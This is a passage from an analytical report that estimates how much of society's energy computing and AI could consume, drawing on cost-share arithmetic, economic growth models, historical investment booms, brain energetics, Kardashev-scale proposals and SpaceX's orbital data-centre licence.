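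Some governments have stopped construction. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 16 data centres worth a combined $64 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Opponents object to the data centres' electricity demand, water use and effect on house prices. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium in April 2026, subject to the governor's decision.

In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a moratorium of at least a year. *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that it froze the Massena project even though the project was to run on hydropower. Alcoa still agreed in October to sell part of the site to a data-centre company for up to $315 million. Alcoa expects to receive at most $65 million when the sale closes and the rest as the data centre is built and expanded.

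## What economic models imply about the share

If energy makes up a tenth of the cost of computing, the world would have to spend about 8% of its income on computing for computers to use 10% of its energy. In 2025, investment in data centres was about 0.5% of world output. Economists' models of AI range from those that cap spending on the largest projects at 1% of output to those in which nearly all income goes to the owners of computers in the distant future. Hardly any of these models include energy, so we have to estimate the energy share from spending.

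### From money to energy

Suppose computing takes a share $c$ of GDP (total output), and energy makes up a share $e$ of computing's costs. Computing then spends $c \times e$ of GDP on energy. If all users together spend a share $g$ of GDP on energy, computing's part of that spending is $ce/g$. A user who pays more than average gets less energy for each dollar, so the share of the energy itself also depends on the average price, $\bar{p}$, and the price that computing pays, $p_c$:

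$$f = \frac{c \times e}{g} \times \frac{\bar{p}}{p_c}$$

If computing takes 1% of GDP, energy is 10% of its costs and all energy spending is 8% of GDP, then at equal prices

$$f = \frac{1\% \times 10\%}{8\%} = 1.25\%$$

A 10% share needs eight times as much spending, or 8% of GDP.

The 8% for energy is a round figure, consistent with Kander and colleagues' finding that most modern economies spend less than 10% of income on it. The 10% for computing is also plausible. *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI that models AI and the economy, puts the price of one of Nvidia's Hopper processors at about $30,000 and assumes that computers lose 30% of their value a year. The processor would therefore lose $9,000 of value in its first year. Running constantly at full power, it would also use about $1,090 of electricity at the average American industrial price, or 11% of the two costs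 combined. Including the building and staff would lower that share. At the Hawesville data centre in Kentucky, electricity was only about 7% of the estimated costs.

The price correction depends on whether the share is measured in final or primary energy. Spending 8% of a world output of about $110 trillion on energy comes to $8.8 trillion, or $20 per gigajoule of final energy. Electricity at $81 per MWh costs $22.50 per gigajoule, so a data centre gets slightly less final energy per dollar than the average user, and the 1.25% share falls to 1.1%. But each unit of electricity takes 2.3 units of primary energy, so the data centre pays about $10 per gigajoule of primary energy, while the average user pays $15. The 1.25% share therefore rises to 1.9% of primary energy, and a 10% share would take a little over 5% of GDP.

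### Why cheaper hardware matters

The money needed for computing to use a given share of society's energy depends heavily on the cost of everything except the energy. Suppose chips, buildings and staff cost $90 for every $10 of electricity. The table shows the effect of lowering those other costs while electricity use and its price stay the same.

| Other costs per $10 of electricity | Energy's share of computing costs | Share of GDP needed for 10% of energy |
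|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10% | 8% |
| $45 | 18% | 4.4% |
| $9 | 53% | 1.5% |
| Nothing | 100% | 0.8% |

If hardware were free, computing could use a tenth of the world's energy at a cost of less than 1% of world income. This scenario is close to the limiting case that *GATE* uses to estimate how much computation a dollar could ever buy. That case assumes that today's type of chip has reached its physical limits and that electricity costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

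Hardware costs and energy use per calculation both fall every year, so energy's share of computing costs could rise or fall. The model's starting assumption is that calculations per dollar grow by 27.5% a year. Gurses estimates that energy per operation has fallen 500-billion-fold since 1950, an average efficiency gain of 43% a year. If both rates held for ten years, computing's non-energy costs per kilowatt-hour would roughly triple, and energy's share of the total would fall from 10% to 3.4%. Using 10% of society's energy for computing would then cost nearly a quarter of GDP.

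Competition among chip makers could instead raise energy's share of the cost of computing by lowering chip prices. Most of the price of an AI processor is Nvidia's margin over the cost of making it, so the price could fall without any change in the technology.

### How efficiency changes the split

The cost-share formula takes spending on computing as given. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to explain how that spending responds when computing gets more efficient. It measures how readily people replace one good with another when relative costs change.

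Suppose a society gets its output $Y$ from two things, computing and everything else. They use $E_C$ and $E_X$ units of energy, and each unit produces $\eta_C$ units of computing or $\eta_X$ units of other goods. The standard form with a constant elasticity is

$$Y = \left[a(\eta_C E_C)^{\rho} + (1-a)(\eta_X E_X)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the weight of computing in what the society wants or can produce. It gets the most output from a fixed amount of energy when the last unit adds equally in both uses, because otherwise it could gain by moving some energy from one to the other:

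$$a\,\eta_C^{\rho} E_C^{\rho-1} = (1-a)\,\eta_X^{\rho} E_X^{\rho-1}$$

Rearranging this gives the ratio of computing's energy to everyone else's:

$$\frac{E_C}{E_X} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{\sigma} \left(\frac{\eta_C}{\eta_X}\right)^{\sigma - 1}$$

If computing becomes ten times as efficient and nothing else changes, the ratio is multiplied by $10^{\sigma-1}$. It falls to about a third at σ = 0.5, stays the same at σ = 1, and rises tenfold at σ = 2. The next table starts from computing's present 0.7% of primary energy.

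| Elasticity σ | Share after a tenfold efficiency gain | Share after a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.3 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 88% |

If greater energy efficiency cuts the price of computing to a tenth, and the elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods (σ) is 0.5, people use only about three times as much computing relative to other goods, so computing needs less energy in total than before. If σ is 2, they use a hundred times as much relative to other goods.

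The share also depends on the weight $a$, which rises when computers become able to do something that only people or other machines could do before. Even at σ = 0.6, a tenfold rise in $a/(1-a)$ would multiply the energy ratio by four. The share can therefore grow even if the elasticity is low, as long as computers keep taking on new kinds of work.

### Rebound

The rebound effect is the extra use that follows an efficiency gain. William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power worth using in more places. Economists usually express rebound as a percentage of the expected saving. If a car needs 20% less petrol per kilometre but its owner's petrol use falls by only 15%, the rebound is 25%, because a quarter of the expected saving was lost.

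For a small use of energy in the model above, the rebound equals σ, so an elasticity of 0.5 means half the saving disappears. An elasticity above 1 gives a rebound of more than 100%, so energy use rises, as Jevons thought it had for coal. Steve Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre found that the direct rebound for household heating and cars was generally below 30%. A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues, which included effects on the rest of the economy, found that rebound may remove more than half of the expected savings.

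AI-focused data centres, by contrast, used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though the energy per AI task was falling at least tenfold a year. If that fall applied to all their work, they did at least 15 times as much work as the year before. The IEA reports that the main AI companies had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. That would mean work per user rose about fivefold.

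But saving energy alone would not produce such a response. If electricity is 10% of the cost of computing, a chip that uses a tenth of the electricity but costs the same per calculation cuts the total cost by only 9%. Even at σ = 2, people would use about 21% more computing, and its energy use would fall by 88%. The table of elasticities applies when the other costs fall as fast as the energy does, for example because a new chip does ten times the work at the same price and power. Hardware prices therefore affect computers' energy use more than electricity prices do.

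### Baumol's argument

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why an activity that becomes more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they would leave, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people still want both, a growing share of their spending goes to services whose productivity grows slowly, such as concerts, hospitals and schools.

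Computing is improving faster than any other activity. If σ is below 1, Baumol's argument implies that its share of spending should fall as it gets cheaper, as farming's did. But people can eat only so much, and it isn't clear that their demand for computing has a similar limit.

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether computing was on course to take over the economy, including whether it replaces other inputs readily enough. He concluded that a takeover was not near, though his data end before the AI boom.

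### What the evidence on σ shows

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity between computing and all other uses of energy. History allows a rough estimate. Suppose the world's few computers in 1950 together drew 1 megawatt of electricity. With a primary-energy factor of 3.5 for that year, they would have used about a millionth of the world's primary energy. Data centres now use 0.7%, or roughly 6,000 times that share, and Gurses puts the efficiency gain at 500 billion-fold. If efficiency caused all the growth, then

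$$\sigma - 1 = \frac{\ln 6{,}000}{\ln (5 \times 10^{11})} \approx 0.3$$

and σ is about 1.3. Making the guess for 1950 ten times larger or smaller changes the result by less than 0.1. With the figures for AI data centres in 2025, the same calculation gives about 1.2. Both figures are probably too high, because they credit efficiency with growth that also came from new inventions such as the internet and from better AI models. In the formula, those inventions raised $a$.

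The growth models use lower values, but for a different kind of substitution. *GATE* uses an elasticity of about 0.6 between the tasks that workers do. That value is based on estimates of how easily American firms replace workers with machines in general, which Michael Knoblach and colleagues collected and which range from 0.45 to 0.87. None of this is evidence about whether a household would give up heating for computing.

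Evidence on energy prices is more direct. A 2017 review of hundreds of estimates by Xavier Labandeira and colleagues found that a 1% rise in the price of energy cuts its use by about 0.2% in the short run and 0.6% in the long run. If the total supply were fixed and computing took another 10% of it, the price would have to rise by about 19% to make everyone else use 10% less over many years, and by about 65% to make them do so quickly. A 65% rise would take energy spending from 8% of GDP to 13%, above the 11% at which Fizaine and Court found that the American economy tended to shrink. The same transfer would be much less disruptive if spread over two decades. In practice, higher prices would also increase supply.

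### Models that cap spending

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American funder Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast of when AI might transform the economy. To make it, she had to estimate how much someone would pay to train a single AI model. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes her central projection, in which spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of American GDP, and then grows 3% a year. Cotra chose 1% partly by comparison with past megaprojects.

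One per cent of American GDP is now about $300 billion, or less than 0.3% of world output. By the cost-share formula, that would buy 0.3% of the world's energy at equal prices. The cap covers one training run, so total spending on computing could be many times higher.

Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, built a fuller model in which AI speeds up the economy that pays for it. According to Open Philanthropy, the model multiplies the quality of AI software, the computation that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. As their product grows, AI can do more kinds of work, which raises output and speeds up research into chips and software. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate production functions for goods, hardware research and software research, each with machines, people and computing as inputs.

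In Davidson's model, once AI can do about 6% of mental work, investors begin to double world spending on AI chips about every three years. Davidson based this pace on the chip industry's past growth, the time it takes to build a chip plant and the growth of munitions production in wartime. The model caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world output, and spending on research into better chips at another 1%. If energy made up 10% of the cost of a training run at the cap, and AI developers paid the same price for energy as other users, the run would take 1.25% of the world's energy. In most of his simulations, AI can do all mental work before any run gets that large.

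Davidson uses an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67 between tasks. With that value, automating half the tasks doubles output, because people can concentrate on the other half. Unlimited AI workers on the automated half would then raise output by at most another factor of four. If AI did all mental work but nobody built more machines or buildings, Davidson guesses that output could rise only about four- to sixfold. Those machines and buildings would presumably include power stations, but the model has no separate limit on electricity.

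The caps are the weak point of both models because they are assumptions about what people will pay. Actual spending has also grown faster than assumed. The IEA reports that investment by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to grow by another 75% in 2026, whereas doubling every three years implies growth of 26% a year. Some of that money goes to warehouses and ordinary data centres, but the total has already passed 1% of American GDP.

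### A model that chooses its own spending

*GATE* has no cap on spending. In the model, a planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, computers, research into chips and software, and other equipment, to maximize people's consumption over time. More computing lets AI do a larger fraction of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each one. Better software improves every machine at once, whereas better chips help only when someone buys them, a useful distinction that the economist Ben Golub praises in a review of the model.

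*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner gains a great deal by bringing forward the date when AI can do their work. When Potlogea and Ho assumed that investors were unsure how far automation could go and that AI companies captured only part of the value of their research, the best investment was still about 15% of world output.

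If computing paid the same price for energy as other users, and energy made up 10% of its costs, 24% of output would buy 30% of the world's energy. A count of the machines gives a similar result. Half of the $25 trillion, spent on processors at $30,000 each, would buy about 420 million of them. With cooling and the rest of their servers, they would draw up to 640 GW, nearly 12 times what all data centres drew in 2025. If the planner spent that much every year and 30% of the machines wore out annually, the power drawn by the stock would level off at 2,100 GW, which would take a quarter of the world's present primary energy.

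The model doesn't include power stations or grids, so it allows 640 GW of data centres to be connected in a year, which no one could do. It does make computers more expensive to buy quickly, to allow for shortages of chip plants. Its only energy limit is on heat. Total computation levels off at the amount that the best possible chips could do with 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That much sunlight is over 80 times humanity's present energy use. According to the paper, future versions should include electricity supply as a constraint, and this could change the results substantially.

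Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's figures. It predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and they cannot identify the main reason why real investors spend so much less than the model's planner. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is equally natural to conclude that the model leaves out whatever is holding investors back, which could include slow grid connections. They also found Baumol's effect weaker than they had expected, with growth above 20% a year possible once AI does 30% of tasks.

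### When computing takes all the income

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models where an economy would end up if AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computation, and the supply of computation grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, feeding people and doing science. Other work is supplementary, such as crafts, live performance and hospitality.

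As computation becomes abundant, computers end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. Suppose they left one essential task entirely to people. The amount of that task would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so it would become more and more valuable until using computers for it was worthwhile. From then on, people and computers add to each other instead of multiplying each other's output. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

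$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is the supply of computation, $H$ is the computation needed to replicate all human work, and $A$ is the output from each unit. As $Q$ grows, wages stay at the cost of the computation that would replace the worker. Labour's share of income falls towards zero and computing's share rises towards 100%.

Even then, computing's share of energy would be below 100%. Restrepo counts the energy and machinery that AI uses for physical work as part of $Q$, so a robot's motors and a furnace run by AI would both contribute to computing's income. The computing share in this report includes only the robot's processor. People would also want food and warm houses, which would take energy to supply no matter who owned the computers.

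The size of $H$ shows how far off this limit may be. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain 10^15 to 10^18. Matching eight billion brains at the lowest of those figures would take 8 × 10^24 operations per second. At Sharma's 10^12 operations per joule, that would require 8 million megawatts of electricity, about as much as power stations could generate from humanity's entire primary energy supply. At the highest figure, it would require a thousand times more. AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, and chips will improve, but computing runs on electricity, so it is a strong assumption that it can grow "without limit".

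Restrepo finds that if computation stays scarce for a long time, computers tend to first take over the work that needs the least of it, and wages adjust gradually. In *Discussion*, a response to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) commend him for defining human-level AI in economic terms and describe his predictions as applying to a world with abundant computing.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce as before. He concedes that this argument fails if production needs another scarce resource, because workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects AI to help by expanding the supply of land and energy.

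### Competition for scarce resources

In their 2017 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider machines that can replace workers and that firms can reproduce as fast as they like. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, the growing number of machines drives up its price. Wages cannot rise to match, because a firm can always use another machine instead of a worker. The owners of the scarce resource gain, and people who live on their wages may be unable to afford what they need.

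They do not estimate how likely this is or how much energy the machines would use, but figures from earlier sections give an idea of the scale. A Hopper processor performs about 10^15 operations per second, which matches the lowest estimate for a brain, and draws 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. That is about three times the 485 watts in the lowest estimate of what a person needs for a decent life. A rented processor earns $1.31 per kilowatt-hour, so its owner could also pay far more for electricity than many people could. At that price, a person's minimum energy would cost about $5,600 a year, more than billions of people earn.

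Prices could approach that level only during a severe shortage, when owners have already paid for their processors and would rather keep running them to recover part of the cost than switch them off. High prices would also lead to new power stations, so the supply of energy, unlike that of land, is fixed only for a few years.

Korinek and Stiglitz focus on ownership. People can afford more expensive energy if they own shares in the machines or the power stations, or if the government taxes the gains and distributes the revenue. Otherwise, total income could grow quickly while some people can't afford enough heating.

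### How AI spending compares with past booms

A society can redirect a large part of its spending even in peacetime. In the 1840s Britain's Parliament authorised thousands of miles of railway, and investors who had bought shares for a small deposit had to pay the rest in instalments as construction went on. At the peak in 1847, railway building took about 7% of national income and employed some 250,000 men.

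| Boom | Peak or latest year | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | about 7% |
| American house building | 2005 | 6.7% |
| American telecoms networks | 2000 | about 1.2% |
| American space programme | 1966 | 0.7% |
| Largest technology companies, against American GDP | 2025 | 1.3% |
| The same companies, as expected | 2026 | 2.2% |
| Data centres, against world GDP | 2025 | 0.5% |

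Relative to American output, the companies' spending has passed the telecoms boom but is about a third of Britain's railway peak. Some of that spending is in other countries, so the American share is lower. The IEA expects the world to invest $4 trillion in data centres by 2030, which would average about $800 billion a year, or 0.7% of today's world output. Britain's railway boom was the effort of one rich country, and investing the same share of output worldwide would take almost $8 trillion a year.

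Spending at that level would give computing nearly 9% of the world's energy if energy made up 10% of computing's costs and computing paid the same price for it as other users. Britain's railway spending stayed near its peak for only two or three years, and trains ran on the tracks for decades afterwards. But a computer that depreciates at 30% a year is worth a sixth of its original price after five years. Keeping a 9% share of energy would therefore require spending at the 1847 level every year, unless hardware became much cheaper.

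Instalments on railway shares fell due while Britain was paying for imported grain after bad harvests. Together these payments took money from other businesses and contributed to the financial crisis of 1847. Railway share prices fell by more than half from their peak, and companies never built about a third of the authorised lines. If investors similarly lost confidence in AI, the power stations and grid connections would still be useful, but the processors would lose most of their value before many other buyers had found a use for them.

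## Proposals for civilisations with far more energy

A supply of 10^16 watts would be about 500 times the present one, so everything people now use energy for would take only 0.2% of it. A society with that much energy could give nearly all of it to computers without cutting any of those uses. Such a society is now called a Kardashev Type I civilisation, although Kardashev's own Type I, as Gurses points out, was humanity's energy use in 1964, and later writers raised it. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, about 10^26 watts. Humanity is nowhere near either, but SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now has a licence for up to a million data-centre satellites and describes them as a first step towards Type II.

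### The ranges in the Cognitive Kardashev Scale

Sharma calculates how much computing each type of civilisation could support, in most cases assuming that computers take 1% to 10% of its energy. He measures computing in brain-equivalents, where one brain-equivalent is the number of operations per second that a human brain is assumed to perform. At today's efficiency, a Type I civilisation of ten billion people could run one brain-equivalent per person on 1% of its energy, or ten per person on 10%.

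The paper gives little evidence for the 1% to 10% range. In a footnote, Sharma calls it conservative and suggests that computing's share could plausibly reach a few per cent by mid-century. A few per cent is within the range but doesn't justify an upper limit of 10%.

Sharma considers it plausible that computing's long-run share of a society's energy could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and treats the share as a matter of policy. The supporting figures are the 2024 share, which was 0.24% measured at the meter, and IEA projections that imply 0.5% to 1% by 2030. Computing's share would have to fall by more than half from its 2024 level to reach the bottom of Sharma's range. The top of the range exceeds 43%, the limit on today's grid for a share measured at the meter.

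### One brain-equivalent per person

On today's energy supply, one brain-equivalent each would take a far larger share. If there are $N$ people and a brain performs $C_{\text{brain}}$ operations per second, computers need

$$f = \frac{C_{\text{brain}} \times N}{P \times \eta} = \frac{10^{16} \times 10^{10}}{(2 \times 10^{13}) \times 10^{13}} = 50\%$$

Here $\eta$ is 10^13 operations per joule, ten times the value that Sharma uses for 2026. At 10^14, the share falls to 5%. Both results match the paper's, but they leave out the fuel burned to generate the electricity. Including that fuel, at today's average per unit of electricity, raises the shares to 115% and 11.5%, the first of which is impossible.

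The figure for the brain is much less certain than the arithmetic. Sharma uses 10^16 operations per second, but gives the range of published estimates as 10^15 to 10^17 in one section and up to 10^18 in another. Some researchers count only the signals that pass between nerve cells, while others add the processing inside each cell's branches or slower chemical changes. The table shows the share of today's energy that each estimate would require, measured at the plug.

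| Operations per joule | Brain at 10^15 per second | 10^16 | 10^17 | 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (2026) | 50% | over 100% | over 100% | over 100% |
| 10^13 | 5% | 50% | over 100% | over 100% |
| 10^14 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | over 100% |
| 10^15 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |

It is also unclear when computers will reach these efficiencies. Sharma gives an efficiency of 10^13 for 2035 in a scenario where the largest AI training runs keep growing 3.5-fold a year. Later in the paper, Sharma finds that the same scenario needs about 10^14 by then, which would cut the required share from 50% to 5%. If efficiency kept improving by 43% a year, the average rate since 1950, it would reach 10^13 in six or seven years and 10^14 in about thirteen.

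A human brain uses about 20 watts, so computers exactly as efficient as brains would need 200 GW at the plug to match the brains of ten billion people. That is 1% of today's primary energy, and the estimate doesn't depend on how many operations a brain performs.

All the human brains alive today run on about 160 GW. Data centres drew 55 GW of electricity in 2025, or 130 GW counting the fuel used to generate it. At the growth rate the IEA projects, their electricity use alone would pass 160 GW around 2032. Producing, transporting and cooking the food for those brains takes perhaps another 500 GW, based on the FAO's old estimate for the whole food system.

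By Sharma's figures, the brains do about 1,500 times as much processing as the data centres could if they did only AI work. Estimates for one brain range from 10^15 to 10^17, so the ratio could be anywhere from 150 to 15,000.

### What a body spends on its brain

An adult's brain takes 20% to 25% of the energy the body uses at rest, although it is only 2% of the body's weight. That share is 44% in a five-year-old and 87% in a newborn, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013). Monkeys and apes spend about 8% of their resting energy on their brains, and most mammals 3% to 4%. Over a whole day, an adult typically uses energy at 1.7 times the resting rate, so the brain takes 12% to 15% of the day's total.

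Nerve cells use nearly the same amount of energy in every species researchers have measured, about 6 kilocalories a day per billion cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, so it uses roughly 500 kilocalories a day. Engineers have made chips much more efficient, but evolution could not do the same for human brain cells, so our ancestors needed more energy or had to use less elsewhere.

Humans seem to have powered their brains both by getting more energy from food and by using less elsewhere in the body. They use no more energy at rest than other mammals of their size would, but Judaš and colleagues describe how meat and cooking gave them more energy from their food. Mothers and other relatives also fed children for longer. The clearest example of reduced energy use elsewhere is childhood growth, since human children's bodies grow more slowly than young chimpanzees', possibly to leave energy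 for the brain.

*A model for brain life history evolution* (González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann, 2017) describes this trade-off mathematically. In the model, a body divides its energy for growth at each age among the brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember ways to get food. More skill brings in more energy for the whole body, but with diminishing returns, so a larger brain is worth growing only while its skills bring in enough energy to make up for what it uses.

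With data from modern humans, the model produces brains and bodies about as large as those of ancient humans. Large brains do best when food is moderately hard to get and skills are moderately effective. If food were easy to get, a small brain would presumably be enough, and if food were too hard to get, extra skill would hardly help.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) presents a later version of this model, in which natural selection directly favours only fertility. Brains grow larger as a by-product, because brain size and fertility develop together. The brain still needs energy, but its size may not be the one that makes best use of it.

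We can apply the same test to a society. Suppose computing goes from almost nothing to a share $f$ of all energy, and in doing so raises the total supply by a fraction $g$. Other users have at least as much energy as before if

$$g \geq \frac{f}{1-f}$$

Computing can take 10% of a society's energy without leaving less for other uses if computers raise the total supply by 11%, for example by designing better power stations. For computing to take 50% on the same terms, computers would have to double the supply.

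In other ways a body is a poor guide to a society. Its cells share the same genes and depend on the same body to pass them on, so a muscle cell has no separate interest that suffers when the brain takes more energy. People do have separate interests, and they can vote against a data centre or bid for the same electricity. A body's size also largely determines its energy use, whereas a society can build more power stations. The comparison also gives different answers for different animals, since the brain uses 3% of a typical mammal's energy and 20% of a human adult's.

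### How the competition changes as supply grows

A larger energy supply leaves a larger share free, even at standards of living well above the minimum. The table compares two such standards for ten billion people, about where the population is likely to level off. The first is 4,800 watts per person, above which Lambert and colleagues found no further improvement in living standards. The second is about 9,000 watts per person, the present American average.

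| Total supply | Watts per person | Left after 4,800 watts each | Left after 9,000 watts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1,900 | none | none |
| 10 times today's | 19,000 | 75% | 53% |
| 100 times today's | 190,000 | 97% | 95% |
| Type I | 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 99% |

At Type I, even a very generous standard of living would leave 99% of the energy for something else. People might not want to use all of it for computing. With a megawatt each, they could do things that are now too expensive, such as frequent spaceflight or desalinating seawater for whole deserts.

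Part of any supply also has to go into obtaining energy and building machines. If the energy return on investment were 10, a tenth of the supply would go back into power stations and fuel. Replacing computers would take less. If making a processor and everything around it took as much energy as running it for a month, and it lasted five years, replacements would add under 2% to its running energy. A society that devoted itself to computing could therefore give it a little under 90% of its energy, including cooling, which takes at least 7% of the electricity at today's most efficient data centres.

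### Waste heat on Earth

Computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Humanity now uses about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about 1% of the roughly 4 watts per square metre that a doubling of carbon dioxide adds. Releasing 10^16 watts from nuclear fuel would add 20 watts per square metre. If the climate responded to that heat as it does to carbon dioxide, by about 0.8°C for each watt per square metre, the Earth would warm by more than 15°C.

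Waste heat would warm the planet by 1°C if people released a little over 30 times as much energy as they use now. The economic model *GATE* allows computers to use over 80 times as much energy as people use now. Releasing that much heat would warm the planet by roughly 2.5°C.

Solar panels on the ground add little extra heat to the Earth because they use sunlight that would have warmed it anyway. But at 20% efficiency, generating 10^16 watts would require covering about half the Earth's surface, including the oceans, with panels.

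If computing kept growing at its present rate, it would reach these limits within a few generations. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper by the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues, who calculate that in about a century computing would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, some 10^17 watts. That agrees with recent growth of 16% a year, at which the 55 GW that data centres drew in 2025 would become 10^17 watts in 97 years. Computing would pass humanity's present total energy use in about 40 years, and the 1°C limit in a little over 60.

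### Computers powered by a star

Designs for much larger computers put them in space, where they can collect more sunlight and radiate their heat away from any planet. The best known is the Matrioshka brain, which the programmer Robert Bradbury named after Russian nesting dolls. It would surround a star with shells of computers. The innermost shell would run on starlight, and each of the others would run on heat from the shell inside it. Gurses reports Bradbury's estimate of 10^42 operations per second, which assumes 10^26 watts of power and 10^-16 joules per operation. At today's efficiency of 10^12 operations per joule, the same power would support only 10^38 operations per second.

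Physics allows much more computation than this. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, which is called the Landauer limit. Gurses cites the astronomer Jason Wright's calculation that a sphere of computers around a star could perform about 10^47 operations per second at that limit. Each of these operations does much less than a multiplication in an AI model.

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can do more with each joule. Anders Sandberg, who studied such machines in the 1990s, calculated how fast they could erase bits at the temperature of their radiators, the surfaces that give off their heat. Halving the temperature doubles the number of bits a computer can erase per joule, but a radiator's output falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so it needs 16 times the area to give off the same heat. A civilisation using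 a whole star's power may be limited mainly by the material available for radiators.

These designs devote almost 100% of the energy to computing because their designers assumed no other large use. They show that such a share is physically possible, but they aren't evidence that anyone would choose it.

### Why a civilisation might not want so much energy

A society can increase its computing faster by improving efficiency than by expanding its energy supply. Moving from today's supply to Type I would allow 500 times as much computing at the same efficiency, but would take more than 300 years if energy use grew by 2% a year. Efficiency would give the same 500-fold gain in 17 years if it improved at its average rate since 1950. Sharma estimates that the physical limit for ordinary computers at room temperature is around 10^18 operations per joule, a million times today's level.

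For similar reasons, Bradbury and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that researchers should abandon Kardashev's scale or change it substantially. In their view, how much a civilisation can compute depends on its operating temperature as well as its energy. At the temperature of deep space, the Landauer limit allows 110 times as many operations per joule as at room temperature. An advanced civilisation might therefore prefer to be cold and efficient, which would make it hard to detect by its energy use.

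Others doubt that demand would grow so far. A reader's comment at Centauri Dreams compares the century forecast to a nineteenth-century economist calling for more blacksmiths because the country would need so many horseshoes. Laughlin and colleagues answer part of this objection by tying computing to economic growth, so that ending growth in computing would mean reorganising the economy. But economies can grow while using less of something, as they did with horses. Energy use would still grow along with efficiency if the rebound in demand were large enough.

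### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, approved Starmind, SpaceX's project to build data centres in orbit. SpaceX had asked for up to a million satellites, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites* reports that the licence requires SpaceX to have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040.

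The first satellite model, AI1, should run about 120 kilowatts of computing. A million of these satellites would draw 120 GW, more than twice what all data centres drew in 2025. They would generate their own power rather than take electricity from anyone on the ground, so they would add to both computing's energy use and humanity's total. Computing's share of primary energy would rise from 0.7% to 1.3%. This would be a minute step towards a Type II civilisation, using about a thousand-trillionth of the Sun's output.

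Satellites need no grid connection, and in the right orbit they get almost constant sunlight. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* puts the sunlight advantage over solar panels on the ground at eight times.

Cooling is harder, because in a vacuum heat can leave a satellite only as radiation. Hindustan Times' *The out-of-this-world plan to run AI from orbit* notes that the International Space Station needs six large radiator arrays to shed 70 kilowatts, and quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker on the "basic physical limits". Those limits don't rule out a satellite of this size. A panel at 57°C that radiates from both sides gives off about 1.2 kilowatts per square metre, so shedding 120 kilowatts would take roughly 100 square metres, about a quarter of the area of the solar panels needed to power the satellite. The radiators add weight and cost,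 and so does protecting the chips from cosmic rays, which can corrupt their memory or destroy them. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia, which will supply the processors, has explained how they will protect the chips.

Launching is the biggest obstacle. SpaceX wants to launch 100 GW of computing a year, which would weigh about a million tonnes and take thousands of launches. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, the rocket SpaceX plans to use. If each carried 100 tonnes of satellites that matched AI1's 70 kilowatts per tonne, they would add about 1 GW a year. At that rate, launching the full constellation would take well over a century.

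Launching satellites also takes energy. Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, or 50 trillion joules. A payload of 100 tonnes of satellites would generate that much energy in about three months, so a satellite that worked for five years would generate some 20 times the energy in its share of the launch fuel.

The economics look worse than the energy balance. Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost from one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the finding is plausible because free sunlight saves only the cost of electricity, which is about a tenth of the cost of computing. SpaceX warned investors that orbital data centres rely on unproven technology and might not be commercially viable, according to Refresher's *Šialený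 plán Elona Muska dostal zelenú od vlády*.

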